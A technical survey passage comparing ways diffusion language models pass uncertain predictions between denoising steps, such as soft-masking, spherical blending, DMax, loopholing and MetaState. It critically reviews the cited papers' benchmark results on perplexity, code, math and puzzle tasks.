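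A model gains less from soft-masking when it learns it late than when it trains with it from scratch. After 100,000 additional updates, MAUVE at 1,024 steps averaged 0.211 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.145. After 50,000, it averaged 0.259 and varied much less. Both scores are far above the 0.038 from ordinary masking with the same extra training, but less than half the score from training with soft-masking from scratch.

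### Code and mathematics at seven billion parameters

Hersche and colleagues then fine-tuned Dream-7B and Dream-Coder-7B, a version for programming, on nearly 270,000 examples each. As a baseline, they gave the same models the same fine-tuning with ordinary masks. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of Python problems, and the versions marked "+" check the answers with more tests. MATH-500 contains competition problems. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent with ordinary masking and then with soft-masking, averaged over five training runs:

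| Model and test | Budget 1/4 | Budget 1/2 | Budget 1/1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-Coder, HumanEval | 28.5 → 29.5 | 53.8 → 57.2 | 75.7 → 76.2 |
| Dream-Coder, HumanEval+ | 27.7 → 28.2 | 49.3 → 52.6 | 68.9 → 70.4 |
| Dream-Coder, MBPP | 25.9 → 33.2 | 49.8 → 56.2 | 65.6 → 67.0 |
| Dream-Coder, MBPP+ | 24.6 → 29.4 | 53.2 → 56.4 | 68.1 → 69.6 |
| Dream, HumanEval | 19.0 → 24.8 | 33.0 → 38.3 | 59.5 → 57.8 |
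| Dream, HumanEval+ | 15.9 → 23.0 | 29.5 → 33.8 | 53.0 → 50.0 |
| Dream, MBPP | 27.0 → 32.3 | 43.1 → 48.4 | 58.3 → 56.4 |
| Dream, MBPP+ | 29.2 → 36.7 | 39.6 → 54.7 | 62.8 → 61.9 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 59.5 → 62.3 | 76.5 → 79.4 | 82.9 → 84.0 |
| Dream, MATH-500 | 17.3 → 19.8 | 36.3 → 38.8 | 42.7 → 41.4 |

Soft-masking helps on every test at the two reduced budgets. At the full budget, it makes Dream-7B worse on all four programming tests and on MATH-500. The 3-point loss on HumanEval+ is several times the spread between training runs, so it is probably not due to chance.

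Some of the gains are partly due to a weak baseline. The largest, 15.1 points on MBPP+, is measured against a Dream-7B whose score had fallen from 45.8 to 39.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. Against the original model, the gain is 8.9 points. Soft-masking also recovers only a small part of the accuracy lost to fast generation. On HumanEval, cutting the budget to a quarter lowers Dream-7B's score with ordinary masking from 59.5% to 19.0%, and soft-masking raises it to 24.8%.

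### Agreement between blanks

Passing candidate tokens helps most when the sampler commits several tokens per step. Hersche and colleagues explain soft-masking as a way to preserve information about uncertain positions. Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, tested that explanation on four already trained models, Dream-7B and three from the LLaDA family. They added candidate blends without further training, so the results could not have come from the models adapting to the new input.

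If a blend only expressed uncertainty, the network's prediction from it should match the weighted average of its separate predictions with the plain mask, "cup" and "mug" in the blank. Kawamura and colleagues computed this average exactly for 70 short prompts with two to four blanks, along with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. The predictions from the blends were closer to the geometric mean in all four models. For LLaDA, the distance (Jensen–Shannon divergence) was 0.041 to the geometric mean and 0.210 to the ordinary average.

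Multiplication gives a word a low probability if any candidate with substantial weight makes that word very unlikely. For example, if a word has a probability of 0.9 under one candidate and 0.001 under another of equal weight, the average is about 0.45, but the geometric mean is about 0.03 before rescaling.

Soft-masking can reduce clashes between independently drawn tokens, such as "Harry Wars" when the answer is either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars". After one round of feedback, the predictions for both blanks lean towards the same title, so a clash is less likely, though still possible. A state carried from an earlier step can thus help with an error that arises within a single step.

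Kawamura and colleagues compared the resulting predictions with those of the same model filling the blanks one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Reverse KL divergence fell from 2.20 with plain masks to 0.25 with blends for LLaDA, and from 4.27 to 1.76 for Dream. Only the blends had the benefit of a second pass. Reverse KL also hardly penalizes a model for missing one of two correct answers, so some of the agreement may come from less varied predictions.

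Agreement between tokens committed in the same step would explain why Dream-7B gains at reduced step budgets but not at the full budget, where the sampler commits only one token per step. It doesn't explain why the small model's MAUVE score improves most at the full budget. Refinement over many passes is a plausible second benefit there, but no experiment on soft-masking has separated the two effects.

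### The objection from geometry

Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpolation*, object to how soft-masking mixes vectors. They found that the token embeddings in a 169-million-parameter MDLM all have about the same length, whether the token is common or rare, so they lie near the surface of a sphere. The mask and the average of the top candidates point about 73 degrees apart, an angle that barely changed during training. A straight line between two points on a sphere passes through the inside, so the blend is shorter than the embeddings the network has learned to process.

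Their replacement, spherical soft-masking, has three parts:

- It replaces the ordinary average of the candidates with the direction that minimizes the weighted squared angles to them.
- It moves from the mask's direction towards that direction along the surface. With an angle Ω between the two, the shares are sin((1 − λ)Ω)/sin Ω for the mask and sin(λΩ)/sin Ω for the candidates.
- It gives the result the same length as the mask embedding.

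Nigam and colleagues trained an existing MDLM network for another 7,000 updates with ordinary masks, straight-line blends or spherical blends. With 256 generation steps, the generative perplexities were 66.18, 62.46 and 53.73, respectively. The ranking was the same at all four step budgets they tested, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap at the three with repeated runs. The ranking by MAUVE was also the same, but the intervals overlapped.

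The size of the supposed distortion can be worked out. If both vectors have length 1 and the angle is 73 degrees, a straight-line blend has the length

√((1 − λ)² + λ² + 2λ(1 − λ) cos 73°).

At λ = 0.5 the length is 0.80, a loss of 20%. But the straight-line model learned an average weight of only 0.030, which gives a length of 0.98. That loss of about 2% seems too small to explain much. Individual blanks can have a far higher weight than the average, so a few confident positions may lose more length.

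In principle, the straight-line blend gets only the length wrong. Both kinds of blend lie in the plane of the two vectors being mixed, and that plane cuts the sphere along the arc between them. Rescaling a straight-line blend to the mask's length therefore puts it on the same arc as the spherical blend, although Nigam and colleagues state that it does not. The two blends still differ in how far along the arc a given λ moves them. At λ = 0.03, the straight-line blend turns by about 1.7 degrees and the spherical one by 2.2. Since training adjusts λ, a model could learn to compensate for this difference. Nigam and colleagues did not include the more informative control, a rescaled straight-line blend trained in the same way.

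Their straight-line baseline is also much weaker than the original method. The following MAUVE scores come from separate set-ups, so only the ratios within a row are meaningful:

| Extra training | Steps | Ordinary masking | Straight-line blend | Spherical blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 updates (Nigam and colleagues) | 256 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| 7,000 updates (Nigam and colleagues) | 512 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
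| 100,000 updates (Hersche and colleagues) | 256 | 0.027 | 0.139 | – |
| 100,000 updates (Hersche and colleagues) | 512 | 0.032 | 0.232 | – |

Straight-line blending multiplied MAUVE by five to seven in the longer runs and raised it by about a third in the short ones. Spherical blending roughly doubled the score in the short runs. After 7,000 updates, neither blend had improved training perplexity, which was 24.20 with ordinary masks, 24.32 with straight-line blends and 24.24 with spherical blends.

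The short runs also used different settings from the original. Nigam and colleagues trained the network with a tenth of the original learning rate and started ω_s at 0.5 instead of near zero, and ω_b at −4 instead of −0.75. Their starting values give a blank where fifty words are equally likely nearly two thirds of the maximum weight, while the original values would give it almost none. The network therefore received strong feedback from nearly uninformative predictions at the start, and the average weight fell from about 0.13 to 0.03 in response during training. They also restricted feedback to times between 0.2 and 0.8, as does the spherical sampler. This leaves out the first fifth of generation, where Hersche and colleagues found soft-masking most useful in the Dream models.

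The experiment suggests that a spherical blend is easier to learn from at the beginning. Its 19% reduction in generative perplexity at 256 steps is close to the 22% that straight-line blending achieved after 100,000 updates. It is unclear whether the spherical blend would still be ahead after equally long training.

Kawamura and colleagues also tested the geometry, and found that the mask embedding is nearly at right angles to the average of the candidates in their four models. For LLaDA the angle was 89 degrees, and a straight-line blend with λ = 0.5 had 86% of the mask's length. The blend turned 60% of the way towards the candidates' average instead of half, as happens when that average is longer than the mask embedding.

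They ran the missing control on three of the models, though without training. Rescaled straight-line blends scored below spherical ones in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 6.1 percentage points. Both kinds of blend lie on the same arc, so the difference must come from how far each turns at the same λ, and a different λ might remove it. Keeping the spherical direction but using the candidates' length lowered scores by 0.6 to 4.3 points. A model that has never seen blends is evidently sensitive to their length and direction. Accuracy on HumanEval fell in all four models when λ rose above 0.3.

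With suitable settings, blending works in these models even without training. On HumanEval at four tokens per step, Dream solved 17.7% of the problems with plain masks, 23.8% with straight-line blends and 32.3% with spherical ones. The shape of the blend therefore matters when the model hasn't been trained for soft-masking, mainly because the blend needs to stay close to the kind of input the network was trained on. There is little evidence that straight-line blending seriously hurts models trained with soft-masking.

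### Other ways to pass candidates

Three related schemes use similar blends mainly to generate text faster, and two of them need no training. *dInfer* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a software framework for running diffusion language models. One of its components, iteration smoothing, averages the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and adds the result to each retained mask. The weight given to this average grows over the run on a fixed schedule, regardless of how certain the prediction is. Hersche and colleagues put the reported saving at 30–40% of the passes. The main benchmarks in *dInfer* combine iteration smoothing with other changes, so they do not isolate its effect on accuracy.

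*Latent Refinement Decoding* (2025) instead blends the smallest set of candidates that reaches a given share of the probability, so the number of candidates varies by blank. The blend's weight falls linearly as entropy rises from zero to its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the "cup" blank would get 92% of the maximum weight, compared with 27% under the starting values of soft-masking.

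This method also changes when the model commits tokens. In the first phase it commits none, and runs the network repeatedly on blends alone until the predictions change little between passes or it reaches a limit. This phase produces no partial text, so the weighted candidates are the only record of it. In the second phase it commits the most certain positions, keeps blends at the others, and ends the run early if the predictions settle. *Latent Refinement Decoding* reports gains of up to 6.3 percentage points on HumanEval and 3.8 on MATH-500, with generation up to 10.6 times as fast. Much of the speed presumably comes from stopping early.

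*DMax* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the open masks plain and instead blends the positions the model has already filled. If the model has filled a position with "cup" at a probability of 0.6, the next pass receives 0.6 of "cup" and 0.4 of the mask, rescaled to a normal length. The blend therefore carries the model's doubt about a word into the next pass, which ordinary sampling cannot do. The word can still change until the whole block of 32 tokens has settled.

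DMax depends on a new form of training. Chen and colleagues mask 75% of a text, let the model fill the blanks with its own predictions, and train it to recover the original both from the masked text and from its own flawed draft. Applied to LLaDA-2.0-mini, this training raised tokens per pass on GSM8K from 2.04 to 5.48, while accuracy fell from 92.6% to 92.1%. Speed rose from 512 to 1,258 tokens per second on two GPUs.

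An ablation separates the effect of the training from that of the blend. When the model can fill a position as soon as its confidence exceeds 0.5, the original model solves 78.0% of GSM8K problems. The new training raises this to 90.1%, and adding both the blend and a strict left-to-right filling rule gains another 2 points. When the model fills the entire block at once, training alone reaches 68.2%, and the blend raises this to 90.4%. So most of the gain at moderate speed comes from learning to correct mistakes, and the blend becomes important when many mistakes occur together.

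Without the new training, the DMax blend reduced accuracy to 0% at every setting. Kawamura and colleagues raised the GSM8K accuracy of the same model, LLaDA-2.0-mini, from 83.1% to 87.4% at four tokens per step with no additional training. They mixed a modest share of candidates into open masks, which the model is trained to predict. DMax mixes the mask into words the model has already written, which ordinary masked training teaches it to treat as correct.

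## Loopholing: passing the network's final hidden state

Loopholing (Jo et al., ICLR 2026) passes the network's final hidden state to the next step as one continuous vector per position. It does this for both committed tokens and masks, whereas soft-masking carries forward only a few candidate words, and only at positions that are still masked. In the small models, each vector has 768 numbers, which makes 786,432 for a text of 1,024 tokens.

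### The two outputs of a step

Each step of a loopholing model outputs the partly filled text, which depends on the sampler's random draws, and the hidden states, which the network computes before those draws. Jo and colleagues call the hidden-state path deterministic because the same text and incoming state always give the same outgoing state.

In a step from time t to time s, the model computes the following at each position:

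- input = E(z_t) + LN(h_t)
- h_s = f(input, t)
- p = softmax(g(h_s))

Here z_t is the current token or mask, E looks up its embedding, and h_t is the hidden state from the previous step. The function f is the stack of Transformer layers, and g is the last layer, which computes the vocabulary scores. The sampler uses p as usual to produce the next text, which is passed to the next step along with h_s. Generation starts with a mask at every position and every hidden state set to zero.

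LN stands for layer normalization. It subtracts the average of the 768 numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each result by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. This keeps the carried vector from growing as the model adds it back in at each step. The gains and biases are the only new parameters, 1,536 in the small model. On OpenWebText they all start at zero, so the carried vector has no effect at first and training begins with an ordinary MDLM.

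Suppose the network gives "cup" a probability of 0.6 and "mug" 0.3, and the sampler draws "mug". The next input at that position is the embedding of "mug" plus the normalized hidden state from which the network computed those probabilities. The network can therefore distinguish a doubtful choice from a confident one at the next step. Neither a token-only model nor soft-masking can do this at a committed position.

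### Why the hidden state and not the probabilities

Jo and colleagues' central hypothesis is that a model will do better if it keeps the distribution over candidate words, which sampling destroys. They pass the hidden state instead because it is much shorter and, since the network computes the probabilities from it, no information about them is lost. But the hidden state may also contain information that barely affects the current prediction at its position, so an improvement from loopholing is not direct evidence that keeping the distribution is what helps.

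Length is not a complete explanation either. A model can average the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, and the result also has only 768 numbers. Deschenaux, Ilieva and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on the original method, tried this in *Loopholing All the Way* with a loopholing model based on uniform diffusion. The model solved 38.7% of the GSM8K problems with the averaged embedding and 34.5% with the hidden state. On OpenWebText, however, the averaged embedding worsened generative perplexity.

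### Three steps that commit no token

Take the text "The cat drank its ?" and suppose that the sampler leaves the blank open three times in a row. The masked loopholing model, like MDLM, does not take the time t as an input, so the carried state is the only thing that can change:

1. The network receives the text with an incoming state h₀. It computes a new state h₁ and a prediction from it.
2. The text is the same, but the input now contains h₁ in place of h₀. The network computes h₂ and a second prediction.
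3. The input contains h₂, and the network computes h₃ and a third prediction.

An ordinary model would compute the same prediction three times.

A toy version with single numbers instead of vectors, and without the normalization, shows the change. Let the mask embedding be 1, let the incoming state be 0, and let the network halve their sum. The state is then 0.5 after the first step, (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. If the model gives "milk" the probability σ(2h), where h is the state and σ is the sigmoid function, that probability rises from 0.73 to 0.82 to 0.85. With further idle steps, the state converges to 1. A trained network's state may also converge or may keep changing, and the model could equally become more confident in a wrong word.

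By the third prediction, the model has applied its twelve layers to the same text three times. This kind of benefit is consistent with the Markov argument, because the carried state adds computation and need not add information.

With loopholing, the schedule still leaves about 376 of 1,024 steps idle, but the network has to run on those steps too. An ordinary model that stores its predictions can skip them and needs only about 648 network passes, while a loopholing model needs all 1,024, or 58% more. Jo and colleagues state that loopholing adds almost no overhead to generation, which is true of a single pass but not of a full run compared with a sampler that stores its predictions.

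### Learning to use the carried state

Training uses the two passes described earlier, with the first pass's hidden states as the stand-in. Under the linear schedule, the loss is

(1/t) × Σ −log p¹(correct token),

summed over the masked positions, where p¹ is the prediction from the second pass.

The self-conditioning rate is the share of training updates that use both passes, 0.9 in the main models. Jo and colleagues compared several rates on One Billion Word (LM1B), a collection of short news texts, scoring every model with two passes. Perplexity was 27.60 for ordinary MDLM, 26.88 at a rate of 0.1, 25.95 at 0.9 and 26.34 at 1.0. A rate of 0.1 gives over two fifths of the best improvement. The rate of 0.9 did better than 1.0, so some training without a carried state helps. On six other datasets the best rate was always between 0.5 and 0.9.

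Because of the stop-gradient, the network learns to use the state it receives but not to produce one that helps the next step. At a masked position, the loss still trains the final hidden state to predict the missing word. At a committed position in masked diffusion, the loss does not train the final hidden state, because the loss skips these positions, no later layer passes their final hidden states to other positions, and the stop-gradient blocks any training signal from the second pass. The vectors carried there are by-products of weights learned for other purposes. They may still be useful, but Jo and colleagues did not compare their model with one that carries states only at masks.

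A two-pass update takes less than twice the compute of an ordinary update. Deschenaux and colleagues count the backward pass, which computes the adjustments to the weights, as two forward passes. By that count, an ordinary update takes the compute of three forward passes and a two-pass update takes four, because the first pass needs no backward pass. If two-pass updates are used at a rate of 0.9, the average is 3.9, which is 30% more than an ordinary update and agrees with the roughly 30% longer training time that Jo and colleagues report.

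### Perplexity and generated text

Jo and colleagues added loopholing to MDLM and to UDLM, a uniform diffusion model by Schiff and colleagues. All the networks had twelve layers and trained for a million updates, with texts of 128 tokens on LM1B and 1,024 on OpenWebText. The perplexities are upper bounds:

| Model | LM1B | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 27.60 | 23.05 |
| MDLM with loopholing | 25.95 | 21.90 |
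| UDLM | 31.11 | 25.51 |
| UDLM with loopholing | 29.21 | 23.82 |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.82 for MDLM on OpenWebText, but in the results that is the score of UDLM with loopholing.)

These are improvements of 5% to 7%. Soft-masking lowered MDLM's perplexity slightly more with the same number of updates, from 23.21 to 21.47, although it passes on far less information. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but it does not suggest that the larger state helps more with single predictions.

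Jo and colleagues also tested the OpenWebText models on seven datasets they had not trained on. The masked loopholing model beat MDLM on six, with a perplexity of 62.55 against 68.62 on AG News, for example, but did worse on LM1B. The uniform loopholing model beat UDLM on four, tied on one and did slightly worse on two. Jo and colleagues suspect that perplexity is less informative for uniform diffusion because it counts every token, which makes it sensitive to differences between the training and test data.

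The improvement in generated text is much larger. The next table gives generative perplexity for 512 samples at each setting:

| Steps for 1,024 tokens | MDLM | MDLM with loopholing | UDLM | UDLM with loopholing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 198.72 | 248.02 | 95.90 | 75.55 |
| 64 | 145.48 | 122.34 | 86.24 | 56.27 |
| 128 | 125.04 | 83.10 | 80.39 | 45.47 |
| 256 | 114.05 | 64.76 | 77.64 | 38.76 |
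| 512 | 112.83 | 53.56 | 77.78 | 32.83 |
| 1,024 | 108.94 | 49.13 | 73.95 | 28.76 |
| 2,048 | 107.20 | 44.51 | 75.45 | 25.06 |

At 1,024 steps, loopholing lowers the score by 55% in masked diffusion and by 61% in uniform diffusion. The extra network passes do not account for this advantage, because the masked loopholing model does better with 128 steps than MDLM does with 2,048.

Loopholing models also keep improving at step counts where ordinary models have nearly stopped. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 steps improves MDLM by 1.6% and its loopholing version by 9.4%. According to the formula for idle steps, about 1,240 of the 2,048 steps commit no token, so some of the added benefit probably comes from passes that change only the carried state.

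At 32 steps, masked loopholing performs worse than MDLM, possibly because each step fills in 32 tokens on average. The hidden state carried over from the previous step therefore comes from a text with considerably more masked tokens than the current one, whereas in training the carried state and the current input come from the same text. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because loopholing helps uniform diffusion even at 32 steps.

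Repetition does not seem to explain the low generative perplexity in masked diffusion. At 1,024 steps, sentence entropy fell from 5.64 to 5.55 with loopholing, still above the 5.44 of real text. Self-BLEU rose from 0.213 to 0.230, which means slightly less variety between samples, but real text scores 0.250. Lower variety might explain part of the uniform loopholing model's lead over Jo and colleagues' autoregressive model. From 512 steps on, its generative perplexity is below the autoregressive model's 34.40, but its entropy is also lower, at 5.45 against 5.57.

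Jo and colleagues report the GPT-4.1 ratings only in a chart, which shows that loopholing improves both consistency and naturalness. Even with this improvement, text generated at this scale can still be incoherent. One printed sample from the masked loopholing model stays with a surveillance court for several paragraphs, then switches to reptiles and gives their age as both 280 million and 62.5 billion years.

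### Word prediction, arithmetic and Sudoku

On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 40.46% with MDLM to 52.40% with loopholing. The passages end without punctuation, and the models tended to fill the last blank with a full stop, so Jo and colleagues added an extra mask after the missing word to leave room for one. The model generates the answer in only a few steps, so this gain cannot depend on a state built up over hundreds of steps.

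Scores on six multiple-choice tests all changed by less than two points, with three rising and three falling. Both models scored close to chance on three of the tests (ARC-Challenge, MathQA and WinoGrande), so those tests were unlikely to show a benefit.

The arithmetic tests use MGDM, a masked diffusion model for reasoning by Ye and colleagues that fills the easiest positions first. In Countdown, the model has to combine four or five given numbers into a target number. With 24, 59, 23 and 77 and a target of 29, it can add the first two to get 83, subtract 23 from 77 to get 54, and subtract 54 from 83. Game of 24 always uses four numbers and the target 24. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, without and then with loopholing:

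| Parameters | Countdown, four numbers | Game of 24 | Countdown, five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 45 → 56.3 | 12 → 28 | 5.9 → 10.3 |
| 85 million | 86.5 → 94.4 | 47 → 63 | 35.7 → 41.3 |

Jo and colleagues rejected answers that used numbers not in the puzzle, which the original scoring had allowed. Loopholing also scores higher in every comparison under the original scoring. The Game of 24 results are whole numbers, which suggests a test set of only 100 puzzles. Each score would then have a standard error of up to five points, so the size of the gain on that task is uncertain.

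Deschenaux and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku puzzles with 30 of the 81 digits given. Loopholing raised the share solved from 30.2% to 87.5% in masked diffusion, and from 58.4% to 91.0% in Duo, a newer uniform diffusion model. To match training compute, they gave the loopholing models fewer updates. They took the ordinary models' scores from their group's earlier work. On GSM8K, where small models wrote a Python program for each problem, loopholing raised Duo's accuracy from 17.2% to 34.5%, again with equal training compute.

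Jo and colleagues attribute the gains on puzzles to the model's ability to keep several solution paths open instead of committing to one too early. Another possibility is that each pass continues a calculation that an ordinary model would have to restart. A Sudoku's clues already determine the answer, so there the carried state can only save or extend computation. Keeping several paths open may be one way of doing so, and the puzzle scores do not distinguish between the two explanations.

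### Whether predictions waste fewer steps and swing less

Jo and colleagues tested their account of the sampling wall by tracking temporal KL divergence (the change in predictions over 20 steps) and token-prediction entropy over 1,024-step runs.

Suppose the model gave "cup" 0.6 and "mug" 0.4 twenty steps ago, and now gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence at that position is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31, and the entropy has fallen from 0.67 to 0.33.

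The loopholing models had higher temporal KL divergence than the ordinary ones in the first half of the run and lower divergence in the second half. Their entropy was lower throughout. Jo and colleagues describe this as exploration followed by exploitation. They take the higher divergence early on as evidence that steps make more progress, and the lower divergence later and the lower entropy as evidence of less oscillation.

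Neither measurement shows that loopholing has fewer idle steps, which Jo and colleagues counted only in MDLM. The data fit the more modest claim that the carried state makes these steps useful, but that claim remains untested. During 20 steps of such a run, the sampler commits about 20 tokens on average, and each of them can change the other predictions. A cleaner test would measure the change in predictions only across steps that commit nothing. MDLM's predictions don't change across those steps, so any change in the loopholing model would have to come from the carried state.

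The evidence on oscillation is weaker still. If a prediction moves from "cup" to "mug" and back within 20 steps, temporal KL divergence at the end of that interval is zero. Low entropy doesn't rule out oscillation either, because a model can be confident in one word now and in another a few steps later. A network that mostly copied its previous prediction would score low on both measures, even if that prediction was wrong. Counting how often the leading word at an open position changes and then reverts would measure oscillation directly. The results do show that loopholing models change their predictions more early on, settle sooner and are more certain throughout.

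### The comparison with recurrent neural networks

Jo and colleagues compare loopholing to a recurrent neural network (RNN) that writes text. An RNN processes a sequence one element at a time and updates a hidden vector after each. The carried state corresponds to the RNN's hidden vector, and the sampled tokens correspond to its outputs, which it receives back as inputs.

The comparison with an RNN fits how information flows from step to step, but an RNN moves along the text, while a loopholing model processes the whole text at each denoising step. An RNN must keep everything it will need from earlier text in its hidden vector, whereas a loopholing model still has the committed tokens and depends on them heavily. When Deschenaux and colleagues removed the token embeddings of the answer during generation, their loopholing models solved almost no GSM8K problems. Removing the carried state instead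 cut accuracy by half or more but left it well above zero.

Jo and colleagues think Loopholing differs from an RNN mainly in how it is trained. Training an RNN usually involves running it through a sequence and sending errors back through every update, so it can learn what to store for later. Loopholing doesn't need this run because its training can start from a randomly masked text at any time t. *MetaState*, a 2026 method, is closer to an RNN because it adds separate memory modules around a network whose weights stay fixed.

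The shortcut creates a mismatch, because the model trains on states from a single pass but generates with states accumulated over many. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this problem in flow models, which turn noise into an answer through many small continuous changes. The mismatch grows with the number of passes. If the model makes a confident mistake, that mistake can be fed back to it, and the model may treat it as evidence and keep it. One-pass training also rarely includes the small errors that remain after several rounds of refinement, so the model is barely trained to correct them.

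Jo and colleagues' text samples show no such breakdown, since generative perplexity keeps falling up to 2,048 steps. But predictable text also lowers generative perplexity. The uniform loopholing model's sentence entropy falls from 5.55 at 32 steps to 5.37 at 2,048, while UDLM's falls only from 5.59 to 5.54, so repeated feedback may be narrowing the choice of words somewhat.

### Costs and open limits

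Besides the longer training time, Jo and colleagues list higher memory use, because the model holds a second set of vectors alongside the token embeddings. They also note that training covers only one update of the state, and suggest that training over several steps might make better use of longer runs.

The paper's largest language model has 424 million parameters. After 100,000 updates on OpenWebText, loopholing lowered perplexity from 22.49 to 20.20 at this size and from 27.20 to 26.14 at 169 million parameters. The larger model's generative perplexity fell from 85.62 to 40.10. The benefit does not shrink between these two sizes, but both are small for language models.

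Jo and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no rigorous mathematical framework for loopholing, which affects how to interpret the perplexity of 21.90. In the evaluation, the stand-in state depends only on the masked text, and so does the final prediction. The bound therefore holds for a model that runs the network twice at every step and carries nothing between steps. The actual generator carries its state through the whole run, so its predictions also depend on the order in which earlier tokens appeared. A bound for that generator would have to follow the state through complete sequences of masked texts, which would take far more computation than scoring single examples.

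## Adding a carried state to models already trained

Loopholing builds the carried state into a model from the first training update. LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B were trained without one, and few research groups can afford to repeat that training with a new pathway. Adding the pathway afterwards would be much cheaper. Soft-masking allows this, but Hersche and colleagues state that loopholing "has not been successful in pretraining continuation" and requires training from scratch. They give no figures to show how it failed.

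They suspect a mismatch between the final hidden state and the token embeddings that the first layer learned to process. Ordinary training doesn't make the two similar. A soft-masking blend consists of token embeddings, so it stays closer to the inputs the network was trained on.

Hersche and colleagues also blame the lack of "any scaling", which is not quite accurate, since loopholing's layer normalization has learned gains. If these gains and the biases start at zero, as in the OpenWebText models of Jo and colleagues, a trained network would at first behave exactly as before. But each gain only scales one number. Because the gains can't combine numbers, they can't turn hidden states into something like embeddings, and the trained layers would have to learn to use the new input.

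### A learned translation

*Simple Self-Conditioning Adaptation for Masked Diffusion Models* (Cardei, Ta and Fioretto, 2026) introduces SCMDM, which uses a learned matrix to turn the model's predicted probabilities into a vector as long as a token embedding, then feeds that vector back into the model. One version adds the vector to the token embedding, and another combines the two in a further learned layer.

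A finished MDLM network received further two-pass training with a stop-gradient on 3.25 billion tokens, or 1.2% of the original training. At 1,000 steps, generative perplexity was 23.72 for the version with the combining layer and 42.89 for an ordinary model with the same extra training. Sentence entropy was 5.28 for both. The layer's matrix alone has nearly 39 million weights, but size does not explain the gain, since an enlarged ordinary model scored 43.96. Other measures improved much less. Perplexity on real text fell from 23.73 to 23.10, and a language model's average grade for the samples rose from 33.1 to 36.5 out of 100.

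The result depended heavily on how many training updates used the feedback. Generative perplexity was 35.49 when a quarter of them did, 37.04 at half, 38.37 at three quarters and 23.72 when all did. Cardei and colleagues reason that a trained network already knows how to predict from plain masks, so training it further on them is wasted. That explanation is at best incomplete, because perplexity should then fall steadily as the share rises, but it rose slightly up to three quarters before dropping sharply. The result may still matter for loopholing, which worked best with some plain updates mixed in when models were trained from scratch. Adding loopholing to a trained model with the same mixture could fail because of the mixture, even if the hidden state is useful.

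Cardei and colleagues also list a loopholing model that scores 49.01, but it probably isn't a retrofit. Its scores at four step counts are all within 3% of those Jo and colleagues published for a model trained from scratch. The two papers' scores for ordinary MDLM differ by a factor of 2.5 at about 1,000 steps, so their sampling settings probably differ too.

### MetaState's working memory

In March 2026, *MetaState* added modules around a trained network, or backbone, while keeping all of the network's weights frozen. The modules have about 51 million parameters for LLaDA-8B and 50 million for Dream-7B, roughly 0.6% of each model. They maintain a memory of 64 slots with 1,024 numbers each, which takes 0.125 MiB at 16 bits per number, regardless of the text's length.

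Three modules handle the memory at each denoising step:

1. The Injector writes the memory into the input. Each position looks up relevant slots through cross-attention, a mechanism by which one set of vectors selects information from another. The Injector adds the result to the token embedding, and the frozen network then runs as usual.
2. The Mixer reads the network's final hidden states. Here each slot looks up the positions that are relevant to it.
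3. The Updater merges what the Mixer found into the memory, by the rule new = (1 − z) × old + z × candidate.

The Updater computes the gate z, a value between 0 and 1, separately for each number in the memory. At z = 0.1, a number keeps 90% of its old value. When z is near 0, the number can stay almost unchanged for many steps.

The Injector's output starts close to zero, so the original model is almost unchanged when training begins. Because the modules learn to read hidden states and write to embeddings, the two kinds of vector don't have to match.

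Two-pass training would not teach such a memory what to keep, so MetaState trains over several consecutive steps. Training starts from a fully masked answer, and a warm-up pass fills the memory without computing a loss. At each of the next four steps, the network predicts the missing tokens, and training computes the loss and then fills a random batch of positions with the correct tokens. Because there is no stop-gradient between these steps, the loss at the fourth step can change what the modules store at the first. This likely also affects how legible the memory is. The gradients pass through the frozen layers without changing them.

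Each example takes five passes, but training on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a collection of instructions and answers, took less than three hours on two GPUs. Unlike training, generation runs for far more than four steps, often 50 to 100 in the GSM8K tests, and fills in the model's own tokens, including wrong ones.

The next table gives accuracy in percent without and with MetaState. "Base" models have only learned to predict text, while "Instruct" models have also been trained to follow instructions.

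| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-Base | 73.7 → 76.7 | 37.6 → 46.4 | 54.9 → 59.2 | 52.6 → 53.6 |
| Dream-Instruct | 74.8 → 78.1 | 45.0 → 46.6 | 56.1 → 59.8 | 51.0 → 55.0 |
| LLaDA-Base | 67.4 → 77.9 | 28.8 → 37.0 | 33.5 → 39.6 | 25.6 → 33.0 |
| LLaDA-Instruct | 78.5 → 79.5 | 36.8 → 37.8 | 37.2 → 39.6 | 26.0 → 32.2 |

The average gain is 6.2 points for the Base models and 2.9 for the Instruct models. Repeated GSM8K runs with different random seeds confirm the gain for three of the models, but LLaDA-Instruct's gain of 0.76 points is smaller than the spread between runs.

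### How much of the gain comes from memory

The Base models' larger gains may come mostly from the training data. With a strict confidence threshold, LLaDA-Base needed 154 passes per GSM8K answer without MetaState and 100 with it, while LLaDA-Instruct needed 101 without it. Dream-Base went from 156 to 79, close to Dream-Instruct's 70. Training the modules seems to have taught the Base models something the Instruct models had already learned from instruction training, such as when to end an answer.

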